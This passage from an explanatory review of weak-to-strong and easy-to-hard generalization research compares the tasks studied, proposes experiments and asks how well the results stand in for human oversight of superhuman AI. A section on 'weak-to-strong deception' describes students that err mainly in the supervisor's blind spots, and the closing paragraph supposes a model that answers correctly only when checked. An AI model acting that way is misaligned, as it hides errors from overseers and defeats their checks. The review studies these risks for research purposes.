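| Feature | Text classification | Chess puzzles | Reward modeling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | High in the largest models | High in OpenAI's large models; not visible in Qwen3 and OLMo2 before finetuning | Not measured on the ChatGPT data | Extra math pretraining made unreliable rewards more useful |
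| Larger supervisor-student gap | PGR rises | PGR falls in OpenAI's models; no steady decline in later ones | PGR stays about the same | The larger policy gained less from the same reward model |
| Possible answers | 2 | Often 30 or more | 2 | Any response the policy can write |
| Noise in "correct" labels | Usually low | Low, but some good moves count as wrong | High, because raters disagree | Low for checked answers, high for preferences |
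| Copying of errors | Common, but less so in larger students | Common, but less so in larger students | Common, but less so in larger students | The policy can also discover new errors in the reward |
| Change of domain | PGR fell on unfamiliar reviews | Training on easy puzzles did not help with the hardest | Students usually kept their lead, but accuracy often fell | The policy's responses change during training |
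| Optimization pressure | None | None | None when the responses are fixed | High |

The strong model's prior knowledge of the task is the best-supported predictor of success. The prompting and checkpoint results support it, as does one method in Anthropic's study that relied heavily on the strong model's own judgments. That method worked on math but did harm on code, where those judgments were much less accurate. Chess is harder to explain this way. OpenAI's largest models were already fairly good at the puzzles, yet training on labels from a very weak supervisor made some of them worse. The Qwen3 models solved no puzzles before finetuning and still recovered most of the gap. They may have known some chess but not the answer format, in which case a prompted score is a poor measure of salience.

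A wider gap between supervisor and student lowered PGR in OpenAI's chess experiment but raised it on text. Part of this comes from how PGR is calculated, as an image experiment by Burns and colleagues illustrates. Their supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that scored 56.6% on ImageNet. The students were linear classifiers on top of two models trained on unlabeled images. The stronger student scored higher than the weaker one (64.2% versus 60.7%), but its PGR was lower (42% versus 58%) because its ceiling was 11 points higher.

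The ImageNet experiment also counts against the idea that weak supervision works only when there are few possible answers, since ImageNet has 1,000 categories. Reward modeling has only two possible answers and had the worst results, although the idea does fit the contrast between text and chess.

Noisy human preferences seem a natural explanation for the poor reward models, but random noise in the test labels can't lower PGR on average. Suppose raters choose the wrong response at random in a share e of comparisons. A model with a true accuracy of a then has a measured accuracy of

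e + a(1 − 2e).

If e is 0.2, a supervisor with a true accuracy of 70%, a student with 80% and a ceiling with 90% would appear to score 62%, 68% and 74%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling shrinks from 20 points to 12, but PGR stays at 0.5. The smaller gap makes PGR less precise but doesn't bias it downward. Noise in the training labels could still matter because it can make both the supervisor and the ceiling worse. One result against this explanation is that a Llama student in the study by Le and colleagues recovered 99% of a small gap on Anthropic Helpful, which also consists of human preferences.

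Students recover little of the gap between weak and strong performance when the weak supervisor's errors are easy to copy, as when the weak label appears in the prompt. But late overfitting hurt OpenAI's students less in reward modeling than on text tasks, so it can't explain why reward modeling did worse. The students may still have copied many errors earlier in training.

PGR fell when Jeon and colleagues moved from reviews in a familiar domain to reviews in an unfamiliar one. In Le and colleagues' preference experiments, however, students outperformed their supervisors by more on new datasets than on familiar ones. Neither result can explain the differences between OpenAI's three settings in 2023, because in each one the supervisor labeled the same kind of data it had trained on.

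Optimization pressure doesn't explain the poor results of OpenAI's reward models either, because they did poorly before anyone optimized a policy against them. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a larger policy also didn't exploit the reward model's errors more than a smaller one did.

### Why the 2023 results are hard to compare

Burns and colleagues leave open why naive finetuning gave "relatively strong results on NLP datasets" but "relatively poor results with reward models". (NLP, natural language processing, is their name for the text tasks.) They can't tell from their experiments, because they changed the training procedure along with the task.

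| | Text classification | Chess puzzles | Reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak label | Probability | Single move | Probability |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Early stopping | Yes, using weak labels | No | No |
| Batch size | 32 | 32 | 220 |
| Data labeled for the student | Half of each dataset | 50,000 puzzles | Half of the comparisons |
| Output layer | New, starting from the weights for "0" and "1" | The model's own | New, starting from the weights for an arbitrary token |
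| Result | Median of 22 datasets | One dataset | One mixture of datasets |

Some of these differences probably matter little. For example, early stopping on weak labels raised PGR on the text tasks by about 5 points, far less than the difference in PGR between text classification and reward modeling.

The effects of the other features are harder to judge. Oh and colleagues show in theory that the amount of data can determine whether overfitting does harm, so the number of examples and passes may have affected the results. The initial weights of the output layer may matter too. The text models started with weights for two tokens that already distinguish "0" from "1", while the reward models started with weights unrelated to quality. Nobody has measured how much these initial weights helped the text students.

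The accuracy gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling also differed across settings. Random guessing scores 50% on text classification and preference pairs but close to zero on chess, so chess leaves room for a larger gap. Disagreement among raters limits how high a reward model can score. An extra point of accuracy therefore raises PGR more in settings where the gap is smaller.

Even the chart that introduces the three results compares different students, with GPT-4 for text and chess but a model at the level of GPT-3.5 for reward modeling. It also uses the best method for each setting, which was the confidence loss for text, bootstrapping for chess and generative finetuning for reward modeling.

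### An experiment to separate the explanations

Chess would be a good way to test these explanations because researchers can turn the same puzzle into three kinds of task. The student could write the best move, judge whether a given move is best, or rank two moves as a reward model ranks two responses. The chess program Stockfish could supply nearly perfect answers for all three.

One supervisor could also supply all the weak labels. Take the puzzle in which the best move, Qxc1+, captures a rook with the queen. Suppose the supervisor gives this move a probability of 0.3 and gives 0.5 to moving the queen to safety. A student that writes moves would train on the supervisor's probabilities for every legal move. For the yes/no question of whether Qxc1+ is best, the label would be 0.3. For ranking Qxc1+ above the queen's retreat, it would be

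0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375.

All three students would then learn from the same mistake, given as soft labels. The researchers would use the same positions, number of training steps and stopping rule for each. To score the students on one scale, they could have each choose from all the legal moves in new positions. The yes/no student would pick the move it rates most likely to be best, and the ranking student would pick the move it scores highest. A separate ceiling for each format would show how much the format itself limits the model.

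From this common starting point, the researchers would change one thing at a time:

- To test the size of the answer space, they would compare writing moves with judging them. If many possible answers are the problem, the yes/no student should recover more of its gap, especially when it is much larger than its supervisor.
- To test pairwise training, they would compare judging with ranking. If the pairwise format is the problem, the ranking student should do worse.
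- To test noisy preferences, they would randomly reverse 20% of the correct rankings used to train the supervisor and the ceiling, and keep the test answers clean.
- To test prior knowledge, they would pretrain one copy of the student on more chess games and measure both copies with prompts and probes before weak training. If salience matters, the copy that scores higher on these measures should also recover more of its gap.
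- To test copying, they would replace the weak labels with equally accurate labels whose errors are random.

The prior-knowledge test would need several student sizes, because the 2023 settings differed most when the gap between supervisor and student was wide. It would also need a version with human preferences, because chess can't show whether helpfulness is as salient to a model as a good move is. In that version, researchers could take a base model and a copy with extra training on the text of responses from models no stronger than the supervisor, train both on the same weak preference labels, and compare the results.

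## Which tasks resemble human oversight of superhuman AI

Knowing why students did well on text and badly on chess would not settle which result better predicts how well people could supervise superhuman AI. That depends on how closely each experiment matches the situation it stands in for. Burns and colleagues call a setup analogous if its results don't rely on assumptions that will break down in the future. A faithful test would have these features:

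- The supervisor makes the kinds of mistakes people make. A small language model makes its own kinds.
- The student never saw anyone demonstrate the ability. A superhuman model's best work may be unlike anything in its pretraining data.
- The student can predict its supervisor's answers, as a model trained on vast amounts of human writing probably could.
- The target matters for safety. Burns and colleagues give four examples: whether an action endangers people, whether a statement is true, whether a model did what the user asked, and whether code has security flaws.
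- Something optimizes against what the student learned, as reinforcement learning does with a reward model.
- The researchers choose their methods without correct labels and use such labels only for the final score.

The table rates the experiments in each setting on these features.

| Feature | Text classification | Chess puzzles | Reward modeling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
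| Human-like errors | Poor: a small model's errors | Poor: a small model's errors | Poor: a small model's errors, while human errors count as correct | Poor: a small reward model's errors, or errors that researchers inserted |
| Ability never demonstrated | Poor: pretraining probably covered similar questions | Partial: pretraining included good games, but not always the best moves | Poor: pretraining text is full of human judgments | Partial: a policy can find new solutions, but people can do the tasks |
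| Student can predict supervisor | Poor: larger students copied fewer errors | Poor: larger students agreed less with the supervisor | Poor: larger students agreed less with the supervisor | Not measured |
| Safety-relevant target | Partial: some questions about truth and morality, but simple ones | Poor: a chess move | Good: helpful and harmless responses | Good for preferences, poor for math and simulated tasks |
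| Optimization pressure | Poor: none | Poor: none | Poor: the responses are fixed | Good: the policy trains on the reward |
| Methods chosen without correct labels | Partial: GPT-4 and 14 datasets played no part in tuning | Partial: GPT-4 played no part in tuning | Poor: the best results relied on correct labels for stopping or for choosing methods | Poor: finding the best stopping point takes correct scores |

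No setting rates well on even half of the features. The best move in chess does not depend on anyone's opinion, which is an advantage the ratings don't show. Stockfish can identify good moves that no person would find, so a chess experiment could measure ability beyond the human level. OpenAI gave up part of this advantage by using models pretrained on games between players rated 1800 or higher. A student model that learned chess by playing itself would be a better stand-in for a superhuman model, since its best moves would not come from human games.

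Reward modeling has the opposite problem. Its subject is what developers want to supervise, but its ceiling model is trained on human judgments. Suppose raters prefer a program with a hidden flaw because its explanation is clear. A student that scores the sound program higher is then marked wrong, and the ceiling model learns to score the flawed one higher. A PGR of 1 would mean only that the student had become as good as the ceiling model, so the test cannot identify a student that detects flaws the raters missed.

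Burns and colleagues suggest checking the approach by having third-grade children supervise today's strongest models. The supervisors' mistakes would then be human, though children's mistakes may differ from those of experts working at the limits of their understanding.

### Why current results may be too optimistic

Burns and colleagues name two main ways their experiments differ from the supervision of superhuman models: imitation saliency and pretraining leakage.

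Imitation saliency is how readily the student represents its supervisor's behavior. A model trained on human writing can probably predict what a person would say well. If people label code as safe or unsafe, the student may already represent both "this code is safe" and "a reviewer would call this code safe". The second fits the labels better. Theoretical work on alignment calls a model that learns to predict the reviewer's label a human simulator.

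EleutherAI's Bayesian account of weak-to-strong training gives a sense of how quickly this could matter. Suppose that out of 100 labels, the rule about safety matches 90 and the rule about reviewers matches 99. If the student expects each rule to be right at those rates, the labels favor the rule about reviewers by a factor of

(0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01) / (0.90⁹⁰ × 0.10¹⁰) ≈ 5 × 10¹¹.

To still prefer the truth after 100 labels, the student would have to start with a preference stronger than that. Finetuning is not exact Bayesian inference, so the number is only illustrative. But a student that already represents both rules could switch to imitating its supervisor after very little data, whereas the students in the experiments would first have had to learn how their supervisor behaves.

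Larger students copied fewer errors, but this may not hold with human supervisors, since larger models are generally better at predicting people. The nearest existing test put the weak supervisor's answer in the prompt, and students recovered almost none of the performance gap.

Pretraining leakage means that the pretraining data already contains human-level answers to the task. Burns and colleagues consider it highly likely that GPT-4's pretraining data included simple science questions like those in SciQ, at least in some form. If so, the weak labels only had to elicit answers that people had already written down. A superhuman model might instead develop its best abilities through reinforcement learning, or by combining patterns that no text states explicitly. Such latent abilities may be harder to elicit, because the model was never trained on examples of people using them to answer questions.

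The two problems could make each other worse. In the current experiments, the student's pretraining data contained many right answers and very little about its supervisor. A superhuman model's pretraining data would contain a great deal of text about what people think, but none that demonstrates superhuman judgment.

### An image experiment without pretraining labels

The ImageNet experiment, in which AlexNet supervised two stronger models, tested whether weak labels can bring out a latent ability. Burns and colleagues chose DINO models as students because they had learned from images alone, without labels for any classification task. They trained each student's linear classifier on 40,000 of AlexNet's labels and tested it on another 10,000 images.

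| DINO model | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students clearly outperformed AlexNet, so a student doesn't need to have seen the answers in pretraining. This result is the best reply to the worry about leakage, but it addresses only a mild form of that worry. ImageNet's categories are things that people can see and name, and images in the same category often look alike. A model that groups similar images may have nearly learned the categories before it sees any labels. A concept like "this code is safe" may not be as easy to find in a superhuman model.

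The stronger student also left more of its ability unused, scoring 10.7 points below its ceiling, compared with 3.0 for the weaker student. Two students are too few to establish a trend, but if the pattern continued, people would elicit a smaller share of models' abilities as the models became more capable.

The experiment also doesn't test whether students would imitate their supervisor's errors if they could. The students could adjust only a linear classifier on features unrelated to AlexNet's, so they probably couldn't have copied AlexNet's errors closely even with unlimited labels.

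### Supervisors who are reliable only on easy cases

In a weak-to-strong experiment, the supervisor usually labels every example, including those it doesn't understand. An easy-to-hard experiment, like the one with easy chess puzzles, uses correct labels for easy examples only, as if the supervisor could label those reliably and left the hard ones unlabeled.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measure success by the supervision gap recovered, or SGR:

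SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised).

All three scores are accuracies on hard questions. "Easy" and "hard" describe the training questions, and "unsupervised" is the zero-shot baseline. If prompting alone scores 50%, training on easy questions 58% and training on hard questions 60%, SGR is 80%. Unlike PGR, SGR compares the trained model with the same model used without any labels.

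Hase and colleagues used school science questions, high school and college questions in science and math, trivia that requires combining facts, and math word problems. They defined difficulty mostly in human terms, such as grade level or the number of reasoning steps. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters usually had an SGR of 70% to 100%, even with only eight or ten easy examples in its prompt. On college questions, SGR fell from 74% with eighth-grade examples to 57% with third-grade ones, where the gap in difficulty was wider.

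They also tested training with twice as many wrong labels on hard questions as on easy ones. On the college questions, training on easy data was better than training on hard data once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. The researchers added these errors artificially, and a person's mistakes on hard questions would probably be more systematic and therefore more harmful. This suggests that a supervisor may do better to skip hard cases than to guess.

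Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a much less encouraging conclusion. They based difficulty on the results of more than 4,000 language models for each of six datasets, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty, so that

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

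The researchers sorted each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty, then finetuned models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on the easiest group of MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, did well on nearby groups but much worse from the middle of the range upward. When the gap in difficulty was large, finetuned models sometimes did worse than the same models with prompting alone.

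The two studies' results differ partly because people and models find different questions hard. Kordi and colleagues found little relation between their difficulty ratings and human measures such as grade level, so many of the "hard" questions in the earlier study may have been easy for the model. For oversight, human difficulty is the right basis for choosing which examples to label, because it determines which ones people can label correctly. But some problems that no person can solve will presumably be hard for the model too, and the newer result is a better warning about those.

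Some of the failures may have causes other than difficulty. Some groups were tiny, with about 130 word problems or 76 questions from another dataset, and the models made five passes through them. The models had also already learned to follow instructions, so a small amount of extra finetuning might have helped little or done harm at any difficulty. The experiment used each group only for training or only for testing, so it has no result for training and testing at the same difficulty, which could have separated these causes.

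Burns and colleagues got good results on text with GPT-4's difficulty ranking, but they warn that errors in the ranking may have helped by putting some hard examples in the easy training set.

#### Training a grader on easy problems

The reliable labels can also train a model that grades answers. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, did this with competition math, which comes in five levels of difficulty. They trained reward models on problems from levels 1 to 3, then used them to grade solutions to problems of all levels. They reasoned that checking a solution is usually easier than writing one, so a grader's skill might carry over to harder problems better than a solver's.

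One way to use such a grader is weighted voting, which adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer. Suppose a model writes five solutions. Three reach the answer 12 and get scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, while two reach 15 and get 0.7 and 0.6. The answer 12 wins an ordinary vote, but 15 wins the weighted vote by 1.3 to 0.4. Using a grader to choose among 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% of the test problems. Majority voting without a grader reached at most 46.4% in the same study, but the comparison is uneven because it used only 256 solutions per problem.

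Sun and colleagues also used the graders to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter policy reached 34.0%, and training with human supervision on easy problems alone could beat both ordinary finetuning and reinforcement learning on correct final answers at all levels. This is one of the few results that combine limited supervision with optimization pressure. But the solutions for the first stage of training came from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which were more capable than the models being trained, so the supervision was not weak in every respect.

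#### Which design is closer to human oversight

Burns and colleagues say it is unclear whether weak-to-strong or easy-to-hard training is more relevant. Ordinary human feedback looks more like weak-to-strong training, because raters usually judge whatever responses they get, even ones they don't understand. Oversight would look more like easy-to-hard training if people labeled only what they could verify. But they would have to know what they can verify, and a persuasive wrong answer can mislead them into thinking a hard case is easy.

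People overseeing superhuman AI would therefore probably give mostly correct labels on easy cases and systematically wrong labels on some hard ones, with no way to tell which labels were wrong. An experiment that included both kinds of labels would resemble this oversight more closely than an experiment with only one kind.

### Students that fail where the supervisor can't check

High average accuracy could also hide errors in the cases the supervisor doesn't understand. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, call it weak-to-strong deception when the student behaves well in areas the supervisor knows and badly in areas it doesn't. They studied it by giving the student two conflicting goals.

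The student's main goal, learned from a weak supervisor, was to prefer harmless responses. In the explicit version of the conflicting goal, the loss rewarded the student for harmful choices. In the implicit version, the student also trained on correct labels for helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness. The researchers also trained a reference student on harmlessness alone.

They then identified the new errors, which are the examples that the reference student got right and the student with conflicting goals got wrong. The deception score is the share of these errors for which the strong model "knows" the answer and the weak one does not. A model "knows" an answer if, after training on correct labels, it gives the right response a probability of at least 0.75. If the conflict causes 100 new errors and 30 of them are on examples that only the strong model "knows", the score is 0.3.

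In reward modeling, Yang and colleagues used GPT-2 models and OPT models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. Students usually outperformed their supervisors on harmlessness, but the deception scores were all around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the smallest GPT-2 was the supervisor. The scores rose with more capable students or less capable supervisors.

The researchers then trained policies by preference optimization, in which the student sees which response the supervisor prefers but not how confident the supervisor is. They also added Mistral 7B and, in further tests, Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the pattern was the same. Training only on correct, confident labels did not reduce the score, but bootstrapping through an intermediate model partly reduced it.

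#### What the deception score does not show

The word "deception" suggests that the student works out what its supervisor doesn't know and takes advantage of it. Yang and colleagues favor this explanation, but the score measures only where errors occur, and simpler causes would produce errors in the same places.

In the explicit version, the loss itself is one such cause. Let w be the probability that the supervisor gives to the harmless response and M the student's probability. Whenever M is below 0.5, training adds a penalty with a weight of 0.5 that pulls M toward 0. The total push on the student's score toward the harmful response is then

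(M − w) + 0.5 · M = 1.5M − w,

which is zero when M = w / 1.5. If w is 0.9, that point is 0.6. Training therefore moves a student that starts below 0.5 back toward the harmless response, and the penalty switches off when M reaches 0.5. If w is 0.6, the point is 0.4, so the student can settle on the harmful response. The dividing line is w = 0.75, exactly the confidence at which the supervisor counts as knowing the answer. A student could produce the reported pattern just by minimizing this loss, without any idea of what its supervisor knows.

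This calculation applies to the examples the student trains on and doesn't explain the implicit version. But a student trained on a label of 0.6 will tend to be less sure than one trained on a label of 0.95, so almost any disturbance will change more of its answers where the supervisor was unsure. In preference optimization, the supervisor's labels are also less reliable where it is unsure, so the student gets mixed evidence there.

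Yang and colleagues argue that stronger students are more prone to deception, because the score grew faster than the share of examples covered only by the strong model's knowledge. That comparison doesn't account for how confident the student was in its answers. A better comparison would match examples on which the reference student was equally confident, then check whether the conflict still did more damage on those outside the supervisor's knowledge.

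The researchers also looked for deception without a conflicting goal, by comparing students trained on weak labels with models trained on correct ones. Again, more errors fell in the supervisor's blind spots as students grew stronger. The researchers acknowledge that the supervisor's wrong labels could explain this, and that they can't distinguish this cause from deception.

Where the student makes errors may matter more to the supervisor than whether it intends them. A reward model that is wrong mainly where the supervisor can't recognize mistakes will look reliable in every check the supervisor can make, whatever caused the errors.

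*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) applies a related measure, blind-spot deception, to four settings that span ordinary finetuning and reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback. Blind-spot deception was more strongly associated with a wide spread in the strong model's confidence than with the average risk of the weak and strong models together. The spread might serve as an early warning, and it can be measured without a ceiling model. However, some patterns reversed between datasets, and the tests covered only Llama models and mostly harmlessness data, so it is too early to rely on the spread.

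### The case for optimism and the case against it

One reason for optimism is that the gains are widespread. In experiments by Burns and colleagues on text, chess, preferences and images, students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, and EleutherAI found the same on text with open models. Simple changes to training often helped, and the largest improvement came from the confidence loss, which raised PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Larger students on text tasks gained more and copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. If more capable models also represent ideas such as truth and safety more clearly, weak labels might become more effective as models improve.

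The case against the analogy is that the gains are largest on the tasks that least resemble human oversight of superhuman AI. On the text tasks, the supervisor's errors were hard to imitate, and pretraining had probably covered similar questions, so the confidence loss could rely on the student's own answers. In reward modeling, the setting closest to how developers train assistants, OpenAI's students recovered only about 10% of the performance gap. Anthropic tried one method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, and found no measurable gain.

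Some later preference experiments weaken this argument because they recovered about half of the gap or more, though only across modest differences in model size. The optimistic results are convincing evidence that students can learn more than their supervisors know. They give much less reason to expect students to recover 50% or 80% of the gap under human supervisors, because the conditions that probably helped produce those figures would be absent.

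### Checking whether the student learned the right thing

A method that works well in one setting can fail in another, as the confidence loss did. EleutherAI argues from such differences that people supervising a superhuman model would need something like a validation set. Even if the model happens to generalize well, someone has to verify this with a signal "more reliable than naive human supervision".

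Agreement with human labels can't do this job, because a student that imitates people perfectly would have the best agreement and no gain.

The better signal could take a lot of work to produce, as long as it was needed only for a sample. Experts might spend days on each case, or use AI tools to break it into parts they could check. With 400 such cases, an accuracy near 75% would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, which is precise enough to detect a method that fails badly but not to choose between two similar ones.

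But the cases that experts can settle are likely to be easier than the ones they can't, so a good result on them shows that the student can be trusted on the rest only if success carries over from easy cases to hard ones. The conflicting results on easy-to-hard generalization therefore matter as much for verification as for training. A student whose errors are concentrated in human blind spots would also pass this check.

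### What the plan assumes

Burns and colleagues see weak-to-strong training as one part of a larger plan. Developers would first align a model capable enough to do alignment research, then have it help to align more capable ones. Beyond the two disanalogies, they list six assumptions behind this plan:

- Base models are highly intelligent but do not have long-term goals of their own, so they are not already deceptive before finetuning.
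- The concepts that weak labels bring out can withstand optimization, or need to withstand only a little.
- Concepts such as honesty are natural enough to future models that weak labels can bring them out.
- AI progresses gradually enough that moderately superhuman models exist for some time before far more capable ones do.
- Moderately superhuman models are enough to solve the remaining problem. People might then have to supervise across a gap of at most about 10,000 times in effective compute, a measure that also counts improvements in algorithms.
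- Developers can align a research model well enough to avoid catastrophe without first settling deep questions about human values.

They do not claim that these assumptions hold by default, and they recommend testing them or preparing for them to fail. Existing experiments bear on some of them. OpenAI's text results cover gaps of more than 10,000 times, which supports the hope that this distance is manageable for salient tasks. The chess results show that naive finetuning can still fail across a gap that large. The work on overoptimization gives reason to doubt that a learned reward would stay reliable under strong optimization, especially by a policy that can find rare errors.

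The assumption about base models is harder to test in this way. Weak-to-strong experiments assume that the student already has abilities that training can draw out. If a base model also had goals of its own and could recognize when people were checking it, it might answer correctly on every case they could score. Its PGR on those cases would be high whether or not it was safe to use.
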